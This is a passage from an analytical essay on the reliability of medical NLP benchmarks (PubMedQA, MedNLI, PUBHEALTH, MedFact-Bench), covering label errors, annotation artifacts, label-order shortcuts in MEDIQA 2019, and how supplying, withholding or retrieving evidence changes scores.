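All five labels would be correct by PubMedQA's standard, although they can't all be right about statins. The Cochrane review is the best guide, because it has the most patients and had the strictest criteria for including trials. Even so, it rates the evidence on atrial fibrillation as low-certainty, and its confidence interval runs from a 28% reduction in risk to a 5% increase. A doctor who asks whether to start a patient on statins for this purpose shortly before surgery should probably be told that they do little or nothing, so the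 benchmark's "yes" would be a poor answer.

The later research hasn't strictly refuted the 2011 study, though. The confidence intervals of the 2011 study and STICS overlap between 0.84 and 0.998, so both are consistent with a small benefit. But STICS rules out a reduction in the odds close to the two-thirds that Sakamoto and colleagues estimated, at least for a short course of rosuvastatin.

A model that answers "no" to the PubMedQA question because of the STICS results would lose a point, while a model that answers from the abstract alone would gain one. This scoring suits a tool that summarises papers but not one that advises patients. The statin question shows that this can happen, but researchers would have to look up the later evidence for a random sample of PubMedQA's questions to estimate how often it does.

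### How MedFact-Bench merges five datasets

Anyone who wants a single score across several datasets has to decide which labels are equivalent. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Med-V1* when they built MedFact-Bench to test a small language model, also called Med-V1, that judges whether an article supports a claim. Qiao Jin, the first author, also led the work on PubMedQA. MedFact-Bench combines five datasets into 14,274 claims, each paired with a biomedical article and labelled "support", "contradict" or "not enough information".

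| Dataset | Items | Claims | What became "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 340 | Scientific claims that experts wrote from citation sentences | The dataset's own label of that name |
| HealthVer | 903 | Health claims from the real world | The dataset's own label of that name |
| MedAESQA | 9,106 | Statements from AI-written answers to health questions | "neutral" and "not relevant" |
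| PubMedQA-Fact | 500 | PubMedQA's test questions, rewritten as statements | "maybe" |
| BioASQ-Fact | 3,425 | Experts' yes/no questions, rewritten as statements | Nothing, as the questions have only two answers |

For the last two datasets, a language model rewrote each question as a statement that would be true if the answer were "yes". The answer "yes" became "support", "no" became "contradict" and "maybe" became "not enough information". The PubMedQA abstracts still lack their conclusions.

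The treatment of "maybe" changes the label's meaning. Most "maybe" abstracts do contain relevant information, but it is mixed. Med-V1's five-point scale, from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement), can represent this. Its instructions reserve 0 for articles that don't address the claim or have too little information about it. Tentative support gets +1, and mixed or indirect evidence against the claim gets −1. For the final score, however, Jin, Fang and colleagues counted both positive ratings as "support" and both negative ratings as "contradict".

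When a claim says a drug helps with diseases A and B, but the abstract shows it helps only with A, PubMedQA's label is "maybe", which MedFact-Bench converts to "not enough information". A model that sensibly rates this as partial agreement will have its answer converted to "support" and marked wrong. To be marked correct, it would have to rate the abstract as uninformative.

About 55 of the 500 PubMedQA items are labeled "maybe". A model that gave all of them +1 or −1 would lose 11 percentage points on PubMedQA-Fact and 2.2 points on the overall score, which is the plain average of the accuracies on the five datasets. The large 2024 and 2025 models that Jin, Fang and colleagues tested, from Llama-3.3-70B to GPT-5, differed by less than that, with averages from 71.7% to 73.6%. If two of them treated mixed evidence differently, this alone could determine which scored higher.

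The plain average also gives small datasets a lot of influence. One SciFact claim counts as much as 27 MedAESQA claims.

Converting PubMedQA's "no" to "contradict" causes a milder problem, because "no" may mean only that a study was too small to find a difference. A model might reasonably rate such a study 0, for insufficient information, but the expected label is "contradict".

Med-V1 has only three billion parameters, but its two versions averaged 72.8% and 73.2%, about the same as GPT-5. The general models they started from, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, scored 51.1% and 51.5%. The gain came from training on 1.5 million claim-article pairs. A language model wrote the claims, and a panel of three models labelled the pairs. About 8% of MedFact-Bench's source articles also appeared in that training data, but excluding the affected items changed the averages by less than a point.

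Such different models all stop at about the same score, which is suspicious. One explanation is that many of the items they still get wrong have labels that no good reader would assign. Jin, Fang and colleagues think label noise, ambiguous claims and the rewriting of questions may be part of the reason, but they warn against treating the current scores as a ceiling. Comparing the models' answers to each item would be a useful check, because if wrong labels are the cause, different models should often give the same "wrong" answer.

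### Who was right when the model and the label disagreed?

Jin, Fang and colleagues also examined 200 of Med-V1's errors. For each version of the model, they drew 20 wrong answers at random from each of the five datasets. Two annotators independently read the claim, the article, the label and the model's reasoning, then discussed the cases where they disagreed.

The annotators first set aside bad claims. One was that "a popular treatment to tamp down the immune system" may help a few severely ill patients but harm many others, without identifying the treatment. If the claim was clear, they decided for themselves what the article showed. When they agreed with the model rather than the label, they classed the model's answer as acceptable. They did the same when the label was "not enough information" and the model had correctly found support for part of the claim. They counted the remaining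 cases as real errors.

The table shows how many of each 20 errors the annotators put down to a bad claim or an acceptable answer.

| Dataset | Med-V1 based on Llama | Med-V1 based on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 10 | 11 |
| HealthVer | 16 | 14 |
| MedAESQA | 16 | 17 |
| PubMedQA-Fact | 9 | 13 |
| BioASQ-Fact | 17 | 16 |
| All, out of 100 | 68 | 71 |

The high numbers for BioASQ-Fact probably come from mixing up two of the three questions. One of its claims is that software exists for the automated analysis of FISH images, which show particular stretches of DNA under a microscope. The label is "support", but the article is about creating such images and doesn't discuss analysing them. BioASQ's experts answered whether the software exists, and MedFact-Bench then used their answer as if it described what one article says.

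MedAESQA has a similar problem. One statement lists four treatments as effective against post-traumatic stress disorder, but the article it cites covers only two of them. Med-V1 classified this as partial agreement, which seems fair, but the dataset's label was "not enough information".

PubMedQA did better than most of the others. Of the 20 apparent errors by the Llama-based version, the annotators found seven answers acceptable and two claims bad, which left 11 real errors. In eight of those, the model had understood the evidence but drawn a conclusion that didn't follow from it. For the Qwen-based version, they found 13 of 20 answers acceptable and no bad claims. With only 20 items each, the difference between the versions could easily be chance. Across both versions, 22 of the 40 apparent errors (55%) were acceptable answers or bad claims.

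As a rough illustration of what this could mean for PubMedQA, a model that gets 75% of the 500 test questions right makes 125 errors. If between 9 and 13 of every 20 errors are open to dispute, that is 56 to 81 questions, or 11% to 16% of the test set. The original paper suggested an error rate as low as 1%, but this estimate is closer to the 9.6% of labels that the first annotator, who could read the conclusions, initially missed.

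The 11% to 16% estimate is probably too high for wrong labels in PubMedQA itself. Some of the acceptable answers may be "maybe" items that became misleading only when MedFact-Bench converted them. The annotators were also members of the team that developed Med-V1, and they read its arguments before deciding whether it was right, which could have persuaded them to reject labels they would otherwise have accepted. The two samples may also include some of the same questions, since both versions had the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes.

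The totals of 68% and 71% don't describe the whole benchmark either, because each dataset contributed the same number of errors to the sample. The Llama-based version scored 74.8% on MedAESQA, so it made about 2,300 errors there, of which the annotators read 20. A figure for all of MedFact-Bench would have to give MedAESQA far more weight than PubMedQA.

Still, the review gives some support to the Med-PaLM 2 developers' suspicion that label noise explains much of what strong models get wrong on PubMedQA. They probably overstated its effect, though, because even sympathetic reviewers attributed 18 of the 40 errors to the model.

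### How to count the wrong labels

Reviewing only the questions where the model and the label disagree will miss any wrong labels that the model matches. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gives an example from ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and experts then checked some of the images it had not flagged. About 16% of those labels were wrong too. Unflagged images made up 89% of the collection, so roughly 14% of all the images had errors that the algorithm missed. Medical abstracts are very different from photographs, and PubMedQA's rate could be much lower. But if only 4% of the 375 questions that our 75% model answered "correctly" had wrong labels, that would add another 15 errors.

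It is also hard to find people whose judgement can serve as the standard. To check Med-V1's training data, Jin, Fang and colleagues asked three annotators with biomedical training to judge 100 claims against abstracts, first separately and then together to agree on final answers. Their first answers matched the final ones on 73, 75 and 78 claims when the choice was between agreement, neutral and contradiction, and on 54, 57 and 69 claims on the five-point scale. Each annotator missed about a quarter of the three-way labels, despite having written definitions of every label and helping to decide the final answers. The second PubMedQA annotator scored about the same, at 78.0%. So a good part of the disagreement seems to come from the task itself, and clearer instructions alone wouldn't remove it.

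More time and research can change experts' minds as well. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts and fact-checkers judged 834 sections of chatbots' answers for errors, before and after looking for evidence. All the sections had already raised some suspicion. Before doing any research, the medical experts marked an error in 65% of their responses and the fact-checkers in 47%. Even the medical experts missed both major and minor errors on their first attempt. These results are a reason for caution about PUBHEALTH, where fact-checkers supplied many of the labels, although they had researched their verdicts. They apply more directly to MedNLI, where a doctor's first attempt was the only one.

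Language models can help find labels worth checking. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, which tests medical calculations. AI agents criticised the labels, and a physician co-author reviewed seven of the suspicious cases and agreed with the agents on all of them. This is encouraging, but the result is compatible with a true agreement rate of only about 60%. The physician had also read the agents' criticisms first, much as Med-V1's reviewers had read its reasoning.

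*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* also sensibly suggests keeping questions that turn out to be impossible to answer and changing their label to "N/A", so that a model earns credit for declining to answer. PubMedQA dropped the questions its annotators could not agree on, so it cannot test whether a model would decline to answer them.

The makers' own small checks are a weak basis for estimating the label error rates of the three benchmarks. A better check would use a random sample of test items, chosen regardless of how any model had answered, and annotators who saw neither the labels nor a model's reasoning. If about 10% of the labels are wrong, a sample of roughly 220 of PubMedQA's 500 test questions would give the rate to within three percentage points either way. The same precision would require about 290 claims for PUBHEALTH and 300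 pairs for MedNLI.

The annotators should also record separate answers on what the text supports, what the study shows and what is true. If they gave only one label, two annotators could disagree about the statin item just because one was judging the abstract and the other was thinking of STICS.

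## Can a model score well without reading the evidence?

A model can predict the correct label without comparing the claim with its evidence, because the claim's wording or source website may hint at the answer. Researchers look for such hints with a partial-input baseline, usually a simple model trained on items without their evidence and tested on new items that also lack it.

Herlihy and Rudinger trained a classifier on MedNLI's hypotheses alone. It labelled 62.6% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Answering 44% of the pairs correctly and guessing the rest would give the same score. A similar classifier scored 61.9% on MedNLI in Romanov and Shivade's test, 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% on MultiNLI, which is newer than SNLI and has more varied text. The doctors who wrote MedNLI's hypotheses therefore left about as many clues to the answers as the ordinary paid workers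 who wrote the hypotheses in the other two datasets.

These scores show that MedNLI contains clues, but not that any particular model used them. A model that understood both sentences perfectly would also get the easy pairs right. The classifier could also learn the doctors' habits from 11,232 training pairs. A chat model that has never trained on MedNLI couldn't learn them that way, though it may have picked up similar habits from SNLI, which is public.

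A low score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of clues, either. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two current 27-billion-parameter models given only the hypotheses had F1 scores between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It presents this as evidence that the dataset is robust. But nobody had trained these models on the dataset's hypotheses. Without a premise, a model might reasonably answer "neutral" nearly every time, which would produce a low F1 whatever the hypotheses contained.

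Partial-input baselines also miss shortcuts that use both sentences. Nam, Yoon and Jung (2019), in *Surf at MEDIQA 2019*, examined pairs that BioBERT correctly labelled "entailment" and a second model got wrong. In seven of the ten where BioBERT was most confident, the hypothesis repeated words from the premise. A model can count shared words without understanding either sentence, but no test on hypotheses alone would reveal this. (BioBERT didn't apply the shortcut consistently. It answered "neutral" for one pair whose two sentences were identical.)

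A model's mistakes are better evidence of what it relied on. *Pentagon at MEDIQA 2019* (2019) describes a model that saw the premises but tended to answer "contradiction" when a confusing hypothesis contained a negation. For example, it gave that answer for "the patient did not have an opioid overdose", where the label was "neutral". Its developers attributed this to the training data, in which contradictions often contain words such as "not". This suggests that the model had learned to associate negation with contradiction, though one printed example can't show how often it relied on that association.

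### How the doctors gave the labels away

To find the clues, Herlihy and Rudinger measured how strongly each word in the training hypotheses was linked to each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A PMI of 0 therefore means no link. Since each label covers about a third of the text, a word that appeared under only one label would have a PMI of log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

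A rare word can reach that maximum by chance. Herlihy and Rudinger therefore ignored words that occurred fewer than five times and added 50 to every count. The adjusted measure favours words that are both common and concentrated in one class. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, has adjusted counts of 55, 50 and 50 and a PMI of only about 0.09. A word that occurs 100 times, again only in contradictions, has a PMI of about 0.85.

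They treated a medical phrase such as "brain injury" as one word. The highest-ranked terms included:

- **entailment:** "high risk", "possible", "comorbidities", "responsive"
- **neutral:** "smoking", "obesity", "joint pain", "head injury"
- **contradiction:** "normal heart rhythm", "normal creatinine", "no history of falls", "no treatment"

None of the top terms appears in more than 0.42% of the hypotheses with its label, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues. However, eight of the top 15 terms for contradiction begin with "normal", and the classifier processed each word separately, so all eight would have given it the same clue. Hypothesis length did not help, because the averages for the three labels are all between 5.2 and 5.6 words. In SNLI, entailed hypotheses tend to be shorter and neutral ones longer.

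Herlihy and Rudinger suspected that the doctors had a habit for each label. They used software to identify the medical terms in all 14,049 pairs, picked out the pairs that fitted each habit, and counted their labels. If the habits were unrelated to the labels, each label would account for about a third of the pairs that fitted a given habit.

| Habit | Example | Most common label | Share of matching pairs |
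|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a specific term with a general one | The premise mentions clindamycin, the hypothesis an antibiotic | entailment | 45.2% |
| Suggest a plausible cause | The premise mentions an altered mental state, the hypothesis a drug overdose | neutral | 57.8% |
| Say that everything is fine | The hypothesis denies a condition in the premise or calls a finding normal | contradiction | 83.8% |

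All three patterns are far too strong to be due to chance. The instructions may have encouraged them, because the sample hypotheses that Romanov and Shivade gave the doctors are similar: they use a general term, a common related illness and a normal test result.

Some pairs that fit a habit are still good tests. A model that recognizes clindamycin in the premise as an antibiotic is doing what MedNLI is meant to measure, and a hypothesis that denies the patient's condition does contradict the premise. The 83.8% also comes from pairs that the software chose by comparing the two sentences, so it isn't the accuracy a model would get by answering "contradiction" whenever "normal" appeared.

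Labeling a hypothesis a contradiction because it contains the word "normal" often works without the premise, since the patients were in intensive care and normal findings would be uncommon among them. Contradictions were therefore the easiest label for the hypothesis-only classifier, which correctly identified 72.8% of them, compared with 61.2% of neutral hypotheses and 53.8% of entailed ones. A model that had learned to link "normal" with "contradiction" would do well on MedNLI but misread the records of healthier patients, whose scans and blood tests are often normal.

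Having a language model write the hypotheses would probably make the labels even easier to guess without reading the evidence. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a BERT classifier trained on only the hypotheses in SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own hypotheses and 88% on ones written by GPT-4. GPT-4 had therefore used many of the same words that give away the label, and more predictably than people had.

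A more promising approach is to stop asking people to write a hypothesis for each label. *SDOH-NLI* (2023), a paper on clinical notes, cites ContractNLI, a dataset of contracts that pairs every premise with the same fixed set of hypotheses. The wording then can't reflect the label a writer had in mind, although a model could still learn which hypotheses are usually true. Herlihy and Rudinger similarly suggest compiling a pool of medically useful inferences, from which doctors would choose those that fit each premise. They worry that busy experts who have to write their own will produce correct but trivial ones.

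### Removing the easy pairs

Herlihy and Rudinger then divided MedNLI into easy and difficult pairs with AFLite, an adversarial filtering algorithm. Adversarial filtering uses simple models to find and remove the items they can predict. It worked as follows:

1. They turned each item into a list of numbers by averaging the embeddings of its words.
2. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random selection of 5,620 items, and tested each one on items it had not seen.
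3. They gave every item a score, which was the share of its tests in which a classifier labelled it correctly.
4. They moved up to 500 items with the highest scores to the easy set, provided that the scores were above 0.75.
5. They repeated the process with the remaining items until fewer than 500 qualified or fewer than 5,620 were left. Whatever remained was the difficult set.

They ran the filter once on the hypotheses alone and once on the premises and hypotheses together, which divided the data in two different ways. They then tested a classifier trained on the unfiltered training set.

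| Test accuracy | All pairs | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only: most common label | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| Hypothesis only: classifier | 63% | 65% | 40% |
| Both sentences: most common label | 33% | 48% | 37% |
| Both sentences: classifier | 51% | 55% | 40% |

On the difficult pairs, the hypothesis-only classifier fell to 40%, only three points better than always giving the most common label. The drop is unsurprising, because the filter had removed the pairs that similar classifiers found easy. It shows that the filter worked, but a model that can reason about the premise might find the difficult pairs no harder than the rest.

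A model may not use the evidence it is given. Adding the premise lowered the classifier's accuracy on the full test set from 63% to 51%. The classifier pooled the words of both sentences and had no good way to compare them, so the premise mostly obscured the clues in the hypothesis.

The difficult subset probably contains a disproportionate number of pairs with wrong labels, because the filter keeps pairs that are hard to predict, and wrong labels are hard for any classifier to predict. The subset's size is also unclear. By the stopping rule, at least 5,120 of the 14,049 pairs (36%) should be difficult. But accuracy on all pairs is a weighted average of accuracy on the easy and difficult ones, and the published figures for the hypothesis-only division fit only if about a tenth of the test pairs are difficult. That would be around 140 pairs, few enough for chance to move a score by eight points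 either way.

There appear to be no published results for current language models on the difficult subset. If a model scored 90% on the easy pairs and 85% on the difficult ones, the clues could explain little of its success. If its score on the difficult pairs fell to 50%, the clues might explain much of its success, though a researcher would first have to check the labels on those pairs. Anyone with access to MedNLI could run this test using the published identification numbers.

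### One of each label

Another weakness of MedNLI is that every premise comes with three hypotheses, one for each label. Three hypotheses can be labeled in 27 ways, but only 6 of these use each label once, so a model that uses this grouping can rule out the other 21.

This doesn't help a model that is purely guessing, because a random choice among the six combinations still gets one label in three right on average. It helps a model that already knows something. One MedNLI premise reports that a patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, had risen from 0.5 to 1.7. Its three hypotheses are that the patient has elevated creatinine, normal creatinine, and elevated BUN (another kidney test). Suppose a model is sure that "normal creatinine" is the contradiction, and gives the other two these invented probabilities:

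| Hypothesis | entailment | neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated creatinine | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Elevated BUN | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the model judged each pair separately, it would label both "entailment" and get the second one wrong. If it has to use each label once, it can add up the probabilities for each arrangement and choose the higher total. Labeling creatinine "entailment" and BUN "neutral" gives 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, while the reverse gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The model therefore changes its BUN label to "neutral", which is correct, without any new information about BUN.

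#### The MEDIQA 2019 competition

The leading teams in a 2019 competition used this trick. *Overview of the MEDIQA 2019 Shared Task* (Ben Abacha, Shivade and Demner-Fushman, 2019) describes three contests in medical language processing. One of them used MedNLI for training and 405 new pairs for the final test. Seventeen teams entered that contest and published their methods. The organisers' baseline model scored 71.4% and the winner scored 98.0%.

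At least four of the top five teams relied on the grouping:

- **WTMED** (first, 98.0%) used the one-of-each rule and the order of the pairs.
- **PANLP** (second, 96.6%) used the rule whenever its model gave the same label twice in a group. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *PANLP at MEDIQA 2019*, explain that they first gave "contradiction" to the pair with the highest score for it, and then decided which of the other two was "neutral".
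- **DoubleTransfer** (third, 93.8%) chose the most probable arrangement with one of each label, according to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *DoubleTransfer at MEDIQA 2019*.
- **Surf** (fifth, 90.6%) was the team of Nam and colleagues, who got their best result by classifying the three pairs of a group together.

The winning team found that the order of the pairs gave away even more than the one-of-each rule. In *WTMED at MEDIQA 2019*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network to resolve conflicts within a group, and told it whether each pair came first, second or third. The network did much better than the one-of-each rule alone. When they looked into why, they found that the labels followed a fixed order of entailment, contradiction, neutral. After the organisers released the answers, they confirmed that every group in the competition's test set had this order, so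 a program that repeated those three labels would have scored 100% without reading the text.

The table shows how much the two tricks helped the team. The three submissions came from different combinations of models, but each of the other rows covers a single combination.

| WTMED's accuracy | Pairs judged separately | One of each label | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition submissions | 87.2% | 94.8% | 98.0% |
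| Best combination, original MedNLI test set | 84.0% | 89.9% | 98.2% |
| Same combination, competition test set | 82.2% | 88.6% | 99.0% |

On the original test set, the learned order left only 26 wrong answers out of 1,422. All 26 were in groups where the model had already given three different labels, because the network kept those labels instead of applying the order.

Wu, Song and colleagues attribute their high score largely to the pattern in the data. They analysed their model's errors without the tricks because real users would seldom have groups of three. Their 87.2% is the better guide to what their system could do, and it is slightly below the 87.7% of the team that finished sixth.

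Ben Abacha and colleagues estimate that the one-of-each rule raised PANLP's score by 5.1 percentage points, the difference between the team's first submission (86.5%), which didn't use the rule, and its second (91.6%), which did. But Zhu and colleagues also changed the model between the two submissions, so the rule's effect may have been larger or smaller. For WTMED, the average gain across 14 models and combinations was 7.8 points on the same test set.

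Recent tests of language models usually avoid the problem. *HealMed* (2026) and *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) print MedNLI prompts that contain a single pair, so the model can't compare the three hypotheses or see their order. A researcher who puts several pairs into one prompt to save money should shuffle them first. When a system scores in the high nineties on MedNLI, readers should check whether it judged the pairs separately.

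### Guessing from the website

In PUBHEALTH, the clues come from the mixture of sources rather than from people writing claims on request. Readers can use Kotonya and Toni's counts for each website to calculate how well a program would do if it knew only each claim's source. Its best strategy would be to give every claim its website's most common label.

| Website | Claims | Most common label | Correct answers |
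|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 2,132 | true | 2,132 |
| Reuters | 1,971 | true | 1,971 |
| PolitiFact | 2,433 | false | 1,339 |
| HealthNewsReview | 2,403 | false | 839 |
| Snopes | 2,142 | false | 1,131 |
| TruthOrFiction | 496 | false | 172 |
| Full Fact | 168 | true | 65 |
| FactCheck | 87 | false | 50 |
| All | 11,832 | | 7,699 |

This program would be right 65.1% of the time without reading a claim or an article. Always answering "true" gets 52.2%, and SciBERT, the best model in the 2020 paper, got 69.7%. The comparison is approximate because SciBERT's score comes from the 1,183 test claims, while the calculation covers the whole dataset.

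A model doesn't see the name of the website, so it would have to recognise the source from the text. It wouldn't need to recognise all eight, because a program that answered "true" for the two news agencies and "false" for everything else would get 64.8%. A model trained on thousands of examples could probably learn to tell the agencies' clipped headlines from the other claims. The highest possible score from the source alone is 65.1%, though the wording or subject of a claim might give a model further clues.

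The source-only program never predicts "mixture" or "unproven", so its macro-F1 would be only about 36%, roughly half of SciBERT's 70.5%. SciBERT must therefore have done more than recognise websites. Recognising websites can inflate accuracy on PUBHEALTH much more easily than macro-F1.

Among the five fact-checking websites in PUBHEALTH, knowing a claim's source barely helps a model predict its label. Guessing each website's most common label would be right for 51.8% of their 5,326 claims, compared with 51.3% for always guessing "false". Researchers could therefore largely remove the advantage of knowing the source by reporting a separate score for these claims.

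Kotonya and Toni did not include a claim-only baseline, which would show how much a claim's wording reveals about its label. There do not seem to be any later claim-only results for PUBHEALTH alone, either. The nearest comparison is the claim-only macro-F1 of 39.3% on HealthFC. A claim-only test of a current model would be harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised the rumour and the fact-checker's verdict.

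### PubMedQA's lean towards "yes"

No one seems to have published a question-only result for a trained model on PubMedQA, so it is not known how much the questions reveal about the answers. They probably contain some clues, because researchers chose the titles used as questions after seeing their results. For example, "Sternal fracture in growing children: A rare and often overlooked fracture?" sounds as if the answer will be yes.

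Other questions can be guessed from medical knowledge. One asks whether ibuprofen increases blood loss during hip replacement. Ibuprofen interferes with clotting, so a doctor might say "yes" without seeing the study. This guess depends on knowing about the drug, not on a quirk of the wording, so it isn't an annotation artifact. A question-only baseline's score doesn't distinguish between medical knowledge, annotation artifacts and memory of the paper itself.

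The test would also be difficult to run well. With 500 test questions, a question-only model would need about 60% accuracy to be clearly better than always answering "yes", which gets 55.2%. The 450 labelled training questions may also be too few to learn from. BioBERT scored only 57.0% when Jin and colleagues trained it on them with the abstracts included, so a poor score without the abstracts would be weak evidence that the questions contain no clues to the answers. It would be better to train the model on the tens of thousands of questions that Jin and colleagues labelled by machine.

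The high share of "yes" answers can mislead readers even if the questions contain no clues. *DocTalk* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, scored 93.1% on PubMedQA. The human score is 78.0%, but always answering "yes" would get 92.8% on the data used in that test. This is exactly the share of "yes" answers in PubMedQA's artificial subset, so the test almost certainly used that subset instead of the expert-labelled questions.

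*DocTalk* acknowledges that accuracy reveals little here and also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for a model that does no better than chance. A medical version of Llama had an accuracy of 93.5%, barely above the baseline, but a coefficient of 0.675, so it had learned to recognize many of the "no" questions.

The 500 expert-labelled questions lean less heavily toward "yes", but the imbalance still matters. Suppose a model could answer half of them reliably and said "yes" to the rest. If both halves had the usual mix of labels, it would score 50% + 0.552 × 50% = 77.6%, almost the same as the human score. Its macro-F1 would be about 72.2%, the same as the human figure. Neither score would show that half its answers were guesses, but counting its answers would, because it would say "yes" to nearly 78% of the questions when only about 55% have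 that label.

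## What happens when the evidence is supplied, withheld or has to be found?

A PubMedQA score can come from at least four different tests. Jin and colleagues defined two, with the abstract's conclusion hidden or shown. Other researchers give the model only the question (closed-book) or use a search system to look for relevant text (retrieval). Papers often label versions without the original abstract PubMedQA*.

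| Version | What the model receives | What it mainly has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-required (standard) | The question and the abstract without its conclusion | Interpret one study's results |
| Reasoning-free | The question and the conclusion | Turn the researchers' wording into yes, no or maybe |
| Closed-book | The question | Remember the study, or guess its result from general knowledge |
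| Retrieval | The question and whatever a search finds | Find useful text and interpret it |

The machine-labelled artificial subset is a fifth version. *DocTalk* compares its best fine-tuned model's score, which almost certainly comes from that subset, with the scores of earlier PubMedQA systems, such as 63.0% for BioGPT-Large. If the earlier systems answered the expert-labelled questions, the comparison is meaningless.

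MedNLI has no useful closed-book or retrieval version, because its premises describe individual patients whom no search engine can look up.

### PubMedQA without the abstract

Huang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *SEMA-RAG*, tested five models on PubMedQA*, both closed-book and with several retrieval methods. MedRAG searches once, while i-MedRAG asks follow-up questions and searches again. In SEMA-RAG, their own method, the same model interprets the question, searches for up to two rounds and weighs what it finds.

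| Model | Closed-book | MedRAG | i-MedRAG | SEMA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.4% | 44.6% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 53.6% | 52.6% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 47.2% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.2% | 44.2% | 51.2% | 59.2% |
| GLM-4.0-Flash | 40.0% | 46.8% | 48.4% | 51.2% |

Always answering "yes" would score about 55.2%, which beats all five models closed-book and every result for MedRAG and i-MedRAG. The best result for SEMA-RAG is only four points higher. The models clearly have some medical knowledge, so they most likely scored low because they often answered "maybe" or "no" when the answer was uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 192 of the 500 questions right closed-book. About 276 have the label "yes", so it must have given another answer to at least 84 of those. "Maybe" is a sensible answer when the study isn't provided, but only 11% of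 the labels are "maybe".

The retrieval methods searched medical textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of review articles for clinicians. These sources probably describe few of the individual studies behind the questions, so the gains from retrieval may come from better-informed guesses or simply from fewer "maybe" answers. The published accuracies don't distinguish between these explanations, but counts of how often each model gave each answer would.

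Even small models do much better when the abstract is supplied. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen models the standard test and recorded accuracies from 74.8% to 81.6%. These models differ from the five above, so the size of the gap is only approximate. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 77.8% with the abstract, almost exactly twice the score of the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1 without it.

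In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) consider it more realistic to withhold the source documents, since a doctor with a question doesn't already have the right paper open. They make this point about BioASQ, whose yes/no questions come from biomedical experts. It is reasonable there because many of the questions concern established facts that a model should have learned in training. GPT-4o answered 88.5% of BioASQ's questions correctly without any documents, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80.1% in Huang and colleagues' closed-book test.

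PubMedQA's questions look similar, but each label depends on one study, and a closed-book model cannot tell which one. On the statin question, the model could be marked wrong for giving the better-supported answer. Closed-book PubMedQA is therefore a poor test of both medical knowledge and reading.

### Finding the right paper

Two recent studies tested each of their models with no evidence, with search results and with the correct abstract. *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (2026) reports results for two models on 100 biomedical claims, each labelled "support", "contradict" or "not enough information". *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) used its own set of questions, many of them written by language models.

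| Model | No evidence | Search results | Correct abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 100 claims | 55.0% | 53.0% (one search), 62.0% (repeated searches) | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, clinical questions | 60.3% | 79.9% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5, clinical questions | 67.8% | 75.2% | 93.2% |

The last two figures for GPT-5 are extrapolated from 500 questions it had previously got wrong, so the table is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini makes better use of a search engine. With only 100 claims, the differences between Gemini's first three scores could be due to chance, but the benefit of the correct abstract is far too large to be.

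Most of the difficulty in the 100-claim test was finding the right abstract. Among claims with a definite answer, a single search found the correct abstract for only four, and both models judged all four correctly. Repeated searches found it for 12 or 13. A developer who saw only the 53% score might try to improve the model's reasoning, although a better search system would help more.

The models also differed in how often they answered "not enough information". Without evidence, the two models in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* gave that answer for only 4% and 9% of claims. They cited PubMed articles by identification number for 97 and 80 of the 100 claims. The articles existed but were almost never relevant, so a reader who checked only that they existed would be falsely reassured.

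In the other study, giving the models a randomly chosen, irrelevant abstract lowered accuracy only slightly, from 60.3% to 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 67.8% to 65.1% for GPT-5. But a random abstract is easy to recognise as useless. The abstracts a search engine returns are more likely to mislead because they are on nearly the same subject.

### PUBHEALTH's evidence often contains the verdict

The evidence supplied in PUBHEALTH is a problem because it was written after someone had already checked the claim. Kotonya and Toni's models judged each claim from the five sentences in its article that most resembled it, and in a fact-check those sentences may well include the verdict.

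One PUBHEALTH claim, labelled "false", is that under Obamacare, patients aged 76 and older must be admitted to hospital by their primary care physicians to be covered by Medicare. The journalists' explanation repeats the claim almost word for word, but says that Obamacare "does not require" this. If the article contains that sentence or a similar one, the selection method will rank the sentence at or near the top because it favours sentences that resemble the claim. The model can then get the label right from the words "does not" alone, without any knowledge of Medicare.

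True claims can be just as easy to label. One is that a list of chemicals, laid out like the ingredients on a food label, correctly describes a banana. The explanation begins "In sum, this graphic accurately depicts the chemicals", so a model can label the claim true without using any chemistry.

Kotonya and Toni didn't measure how often the selected sentences state the verdict, but this should be most common among claims from fact-checking websites. For news agency headlines, the "evidence" is the story under the headline, which will nearly always support it. HealthNewsReview's items come with a review of the news story that the claim came from. All three kinds of article can help test whether a model understands what it reads, but they don't show whether it could check a new claim.

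#### The argument about missing counter-evidence

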